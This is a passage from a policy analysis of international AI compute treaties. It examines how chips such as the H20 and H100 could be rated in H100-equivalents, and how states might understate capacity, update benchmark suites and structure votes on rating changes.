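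The article sets no date for an update and no measurable condition that would require one. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged it to act, and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, including MIRI's. Four set thresholds, all in total operations, operations per second or H100s. Licensing starts at 10¹⁷ operations per second in *A Narrow Path* and at 10¹⁸ in *Keep the Future Human*. These limits equal about 100 and 1,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, but half as many with 8-bit numbers. The comparison lists no number format.

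Koopmanschap and Barten also use H100-equivalents to describe how easily a rival could find a hidden data centre. They consider satellite images reliable for finding sites above 10 megawatts, and they equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Newer chips provide more computing for the same power. In one MLPerf Endpoints result, 48 GB300s had a power budget of 60 kilowatts. At that rate, 10 megawatts would run about 8,000 GB300s, or about 28,000 H100-equivalents by TPP.

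*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check one another's large AI projects. In an appendix, it equates 100 high-end gaming GPUs with 33 H100s, again by computing power. None of these thresholds or conversions uses a reference workload.

### The case for peak specifications

The main argument for peak specifications is that a distrustful rival can check them. An inspector can identify a chip, look up its design, and run a short multiplication test and a memory test. The owner doesn't have to reveal its models or its best software. The argument is strongest for chips on the open market, which outsiders can buy and measure. For a chip that a state makes only for itself, the inspector needs physical access. If the maker has slowed a chip through its firmware (the built-in software that controls it), the inspector must also confirm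 that the owner can't undo the change.

No software can make a chip exceed its peak arithmetic rate, but a peak rating in H100-equivalents can still understate the chip. An H100-equivalent is a ratio between two chips, and the ratio of their peaks can be lower than the ratio of their real speeds. The H20 has 0.15 of the H100's peak arithmetic performance but is about 1.19 times as fast in decode limited by memory bandwidth, so a peak rating understates it almost eightfold for that work. This weakens another argument for peak ratings, which is that an upper limit suits a safety treaty because underestimating a rival is more dangerous than overestimating it.

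Negotiators could fix this without a benchmark by rating each chip at the larger of its two ratios to the H100, for arithmetic and for bandwidth. In the roofline model, no chip can beat the H100 by more than that factor on any task, so the rating would never be too low. But any rule that never underrates a chip must severely overrate some. The H20 would count as 1.19 H100s, and its owner could reasonably object that it trains models at less than a sixth of that speed.

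Peak arithmetic is also a sensible measure if the treaty limits only pretraining, which depends mostly on arithmetic. It is less suitable for reinforcement learning. On the mix of 80% decode and 20% weight updates considered for MLPerf Training, the H20 should be rated about 0.5, more than three times its rating by peak arithmetic.

### The case for workloads

A workload test measures how much of its peak a chip actually reaches. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend that regulators estimate the computing behind a model mainly from the hardware:

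training operations = number of chips × peak performance × time × utilization

Estimated utilization in language-model training is typically 20% to 60%, so two clusters with the same peak performance could differ threefold in how much training they do. A regulator who uses only peak performance would miss this difference, which a benchmark measures.

Utilization depends on software as well as the chip, so a workload rating measures a chip running software from a certain date. A treaty inspector would have to guess how much later software could raise the rating.

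The parties would also have to decide what the rating should predict. MIRI's draft treaty bans certain training but lets people keep using existing models, so a rating under such a treaty should predict how fast a state could do the banned training if it cheated. Permitted use is mostly inference, so recordings of it would predict that speed poorly. The suite would need short training tests like MLPerf's, chosen to resemble what a violator would do. If a treaty instead capped all AI computing, recordings of everyday use would be the right source of workloads.

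A treaty that stopped large training runs and much AI research would also slow changes in everyday workloads, so the suite would go out of date more slowly. Secret projects could still find new training methods, but the parties would have no recordings of them and might update the suite too late.

For some purposes, states could count the operations each chip performs instead of rating chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such on-chip meters the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals. With a working meter, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would count the same on H20s as on H100s. However, a meter records past work, not how much a state could do if it left the treaty, so a cap on capacity would still need a rating. A count of operations also gives little weight to decode, which can occupy a chip fully while using little of its arithmetic capacity.

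### When the owner wants a low score

Under a cap on H100-equivalents, a state would want its own chips to score low so that it could own more of them. Nvidia had to weaken the H20's hardware to lower its total processing performance (TPP), but a chip's owner can lower its score on a workload test just by using poor software during the test.

The GB300's two results on DeepSeek-R1, six months apart, show how much capacity a state could hide this way. A state that had tested the chip with the earlier software and kept the later version secret would have had 2.77 times the server capacity its rating implied. Nvidia was trying to win when it published the earlier result, so even an honest effort can score far below what the chip can do, and an inspector couldn't have told that result from a deliberately poor one.

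Existing rules against gaming offer little protection. SPEC and MLPerf mostly ban tuning that makes a result too fast, and competitors have a reason to look for it in one another's code. Under a cap, a rival would instead have to show that a result was too slow. The rival could find a deliberate delay by reading the code, but wouldn't see that the owner had left out an optimization.

Inspectors would need an independent estimate of how fast the chip could run. Baker and colleagues list a closely related task, estimating the best possible utilization for a given workload and cluster, among the open problems in verification. The roofline model gives a rough estimate in simple cases. An H20 that serves one request at a time must read all 16 gigabytes of an 8-billion-weight model for each token, so it can produce at most 250 tokens per second without speculative decoding. If a state reported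 60, an inspector would have good reason to ask why. The estimate is least useful for the models that matter most, large mixture-of-experts models spread over many chips, because delays between the chips could explain a much bigger gap even if the state reported honestly.

China could hide its chips' speed more easily than the United States could. Nvidia wants to sell chips, so it publishes fast results even if the American government would prefer slow ones. Cloud companies also run Nvidia's chips and can publish their own results. Huawei's chips are absent from recent MLPerf rounds, so much less is publicly known about them. A workload-based treaty might widen this difference by giving governments a reason to discourage publication. China withheld its fastest supercomputers from the TOP500 even without a treaty.

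### How new weights redistribute allowances

Even with perfect measurements, the parties would have to decide how much each kind of work counts. Suppose they rate chips by a weighted geometric mean of two ratios to the H100:

rating = (arithmetic ratio)^w × (bandwidth ratio)^(1 − w)

Here w is the weight on arithmetic. The ratios could come from datasheets or from two tests, one limited by arithmetic and the other by bandwidth. For the H20, the ratios are 0.15 and 1.19. With 80% of the weight on arithmetic, its rating is

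0.15^0.8 × 1.19^0.2 = 0.23

and with 40% it is

0.15^0.4 × 1.19^0.6 = 0.52

The H20's rating rises 2.3-fold, although neither chip has changed. Each shift of ten percentage points of weight from arithmetic to bandwidth raises the rating by about 23%.

The geometric mean has one clear advantage over a simple average: the choice of reference chip doesn't affect chips' relative ratings. With equal weights and the H100 as the unit, a simple average rates the H20 at 0.67 H100s. With the H20 as the unit, it rates the H100 at 3.75 H20s, which makes the H20 worth only 0.27 H100s. The geometric mean gives 0.42 H100s either way.

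Its disadvantage is that it doesn't predict how long a mixture of jobs takes. If an H100 spends 80% of its time on arithmetic-limited work and 20% on bandwidth-limited work, the H20 does the same mixture at 0.18 of the H100's speed. If the split is 40% and 60%, the H20 runs at 0.32 of the H100's speed. Rating chips by their total time on the mixture therefore reduces the jump in the H20's rating to 1.7-fold but doesn't remove it.

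The jump matters once a cap depends on the rating. Suppose two states may each own 100,000 H100-equivalents. State A has 100,000 H100s. State B has 440,000 H20s, which also count as about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the old rating of 0.23 (0.227 before rounding). The parties then lower the weight on arithmetic from 80% to 40%.

To link the two suites, the parties would multiply all new scores by whatever factor keeps one chip's score the same. The H100 is the natural choice, but by definition it scores 1 on both suites, so the factor is 1 and nothing changes. The parties could also keep the H20's rating constant, or the combined total of both states:

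| What the link keeps constant | State A's total | State B's total |
|---|---|---|
| (before the change) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| the H100's rating | 100,000 | 229,000 |
| the H20's rating | 44,000 | 100,000 |
| the combined total | 61,000 | 139,000 |

With a link through the H100, State B is far over its cap and would have to give up about 248,000 chips. With a link through the H20, State A could more than double its stock. In every case State B's total becomes 2.3 times State A's. The new weights changed the ratio between the two chips' scores, and a link can't undo that because it multiplies all scores by the same number.

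Separate factors for each kind of chip would bring both totals back to 100,000, but only by restoring the old ratings, so the update would have no effect. The parties could instead raise State B's cap to 229,000, much as the EU recalculated each carmaker's limit, but State B would then be tempted, as the carmakers were, to inflate its scores during the changeover.

Negotiators would know in advance who would gain. The same change of weights would raise the H200's rating from 1.07 to 1.24, while the B300, rated by its 16-bit performance, would stay at about 2.4. A state that owned mainly B300s could therefore support the change without losing anything, while an owner of H20s would oppose it even if the new weights represented current workloads better.

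### Deciding when to update

Published proposals already include regular reviews, emergency changes and vetoes for thresholds, but not for workloads. The rest of the procedure discussed here is inferred from MLPerf, SPEC CPU, the driving cycle and similar cases, and nobody has tried it in a compute treaty.

Erben and colleagues compare three ways for a regulator to keep a training threshold current: setting it at a fixed fraction of the largest known training run, such as a tenth; reviewing it at set intervals, for which they suggest twice a year; or having a permanent expert body assess it continuously, which they tentatively prefer. They also mention emergency changes and minimum periods between adjustments.

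Companies could exploit any of these methods. According to Erben and colleagues, a company could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose, or schedule its projects around a known review date. Similarly, just before a review, a state could release recordings of its AI use that it had selected to give its own chips low ratings.

A trigger based on measured drift would leave less to the parties' discretion. Inspectors would regularly run a sample of current work on the most common chips and compare the speed ratios with those on the official suite. An update would start when the two ratios for any pair of chips differed by more than, say, 25%. The limit has to be well above the measurement error, since even an averaged MLPerf Training result is accurate only to about 5%. In the H20 example, a shift of 11 percentage points from arithmetic to bandwidth would trigger an update.

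Such a trigger would probably fire often. MLPerf Inference added six language tests in the two and a half years to September 2026, and MIRI's draft allows more time than that between review conferences. The draft's technical body could propose changes sooner but would not have to. A numerical trigger would also avoid the problem with Article 51, under which the Commission decides when an update is necessary. Whether the trigger fired would still depend on who supplied the sample of current work, and the parties would have to agree on the supplier before they knew the results.

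### An overlap round

In an overlap round, inspectors would run the old and new suites on every type of chip that the parties own, with the same software versions where possible. MLPerf Training had one such round for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. An overlap can't prevent the redistribution of allowances, but it would let the parties measure it, rather than guess its size, before the new ratings became binding. The losing side would also learn how much it would lose by agreeing.

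The parties could phase in the change by limiting how far any rating may move in one round. With a limit of 10%, the H20's rise from 0.23 to 0.52 would take nine rounds, or more than four years at two rounds a year. Workloads would probably have shifted again by then. A slow transition gives states time to adjust, but the official ratings are wrong for most of the transition.

### Undisclosed variants

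MLPerf reveals its random seeds late, and Artificial Analysis keeps most of its agent recordings private, so that makers can't tune to the exact test. Doing the same in a treaty that caps compute, by changing a model's dimensions or prompt lengths shortly before the test, could make the ratings worse. Owners under a cap want low scores, and a surprise workload is likely to give them one because engineers have no time to tune for it.

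Undisclosed variants would be more useful for catching software that a state might write to recognize the official test and slow down. If a slightly altered version of the test ran much faster than the official one, inspectors would know something was wrong. The official rating should therefore come from a workload that everyone has had months to tune for, with undisclosed variants used only as a check.

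### Letting each side nominate workloads

The parties might accept a suite more readily if each side chose half of it. This would also bring in work that the other side doesn't do or doesn't know about. But each side would gain from choosing workloads that make its own chips look slow and its rival's look fast. State B, which has H20s, would nominate long prompts with very short answers, on which the H20 rates 0.15. State A would nominate decode for one request at a time, on which the H20 rates 1.19. With equal weights, the H20's overall rating would be 0.42, whatever work the two states do.

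The parties could limit this by requiring evidence for each nomination, such as recordings showing that the task uses at least 5% of the nominating side's AI computing. They could set the weights from the recorded shares instead of giving each side half. Recorded use would be the wrong evidence for a treaty that bans training, however, and the two sides would have to argue about which methods a violator would choose.

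### Scoring by the best result

The most direct answer to withheld software is to rate each type of chip by the best valid result anyone has achieved with it. Keeping software secret would then not lower a chip's rating if someone else had written software that was just as good. Each side would have a reason to tune software for the other's chips, and cloud companies and universities could submit results too.

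Scoring each chip by its best public result would work better for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's. Many companies around the world know how to program Nvidia's chips, and Microsoft came within 1% of the best MLPerf results on one test. Fewer outsiders have Huawei's Ascend chips or experience with them. If China kept its newest chips at home, the best public result might come from a team that wanted it to be low. The scores would then be close to the true speed for American chips but too low for Chinese ones.

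A minimum rating based on the hardware would reduce this imbalance. Suppose training can reach at most 60% of peak, the top of the range that Erben and colleagues give. A state that demonstrated only 20% would hide two-thirds of its chips' speed. If the treaty never credited a chip with less than 40% of peak, the state could hide at most a third. The rule would overrate chips whose software really is immature, but the owner could improve it later. This would combine the two kinds of rating, because inspectors would check the peak on the chip itself and the workloads would determine how far above the minimum the rating goes.

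Negotiators would have to base the minimum for decode on memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic throughput, since even well-tuned decode uses little of a chip's peak arithmetic throughput. They would also need different minimums for different cluster sizes, because chips in a large cluster spend more time waiting for one another.

### The voting rule

MIRI's draft gives the United States and China each a veto over every lasting change. This protects both from unexpected changes, but it would probably keep the suite from being updated. In the two-state example with a link through the H100, State B would veto the new weights because it would lose more than half of its allowed chips. An emergency change would help only briefly, since State B could let it lapse after 30 days. A council of two has no majority unless both members agree, so it can't settle such disagreements by majority vote as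 MLCommons can with its two dozen submitters.

Reversing the default, so that a change took effect unless both states objected, would create the opposite problem. The side that gained from a change would never object, so every proposal that favoured one side would pass, and whoever wrote the proposals would control the ratings.

A more promising rule would let states veto the method but not each result. The parties would agree in advance on how to sample current work, how to turn the samples into weights, and how large a drift requires an update. The technical body would then calculate new ratings without a vote. States might accept this more easily at the start, when each knows which chips it owns but not whether future work will depend more on arithmetic or memory. The agreement would be hardest to keep when the first large update disadvantaged one of them, because MIRI's draft, like many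 arms-control treaties, lets a state withdraw.
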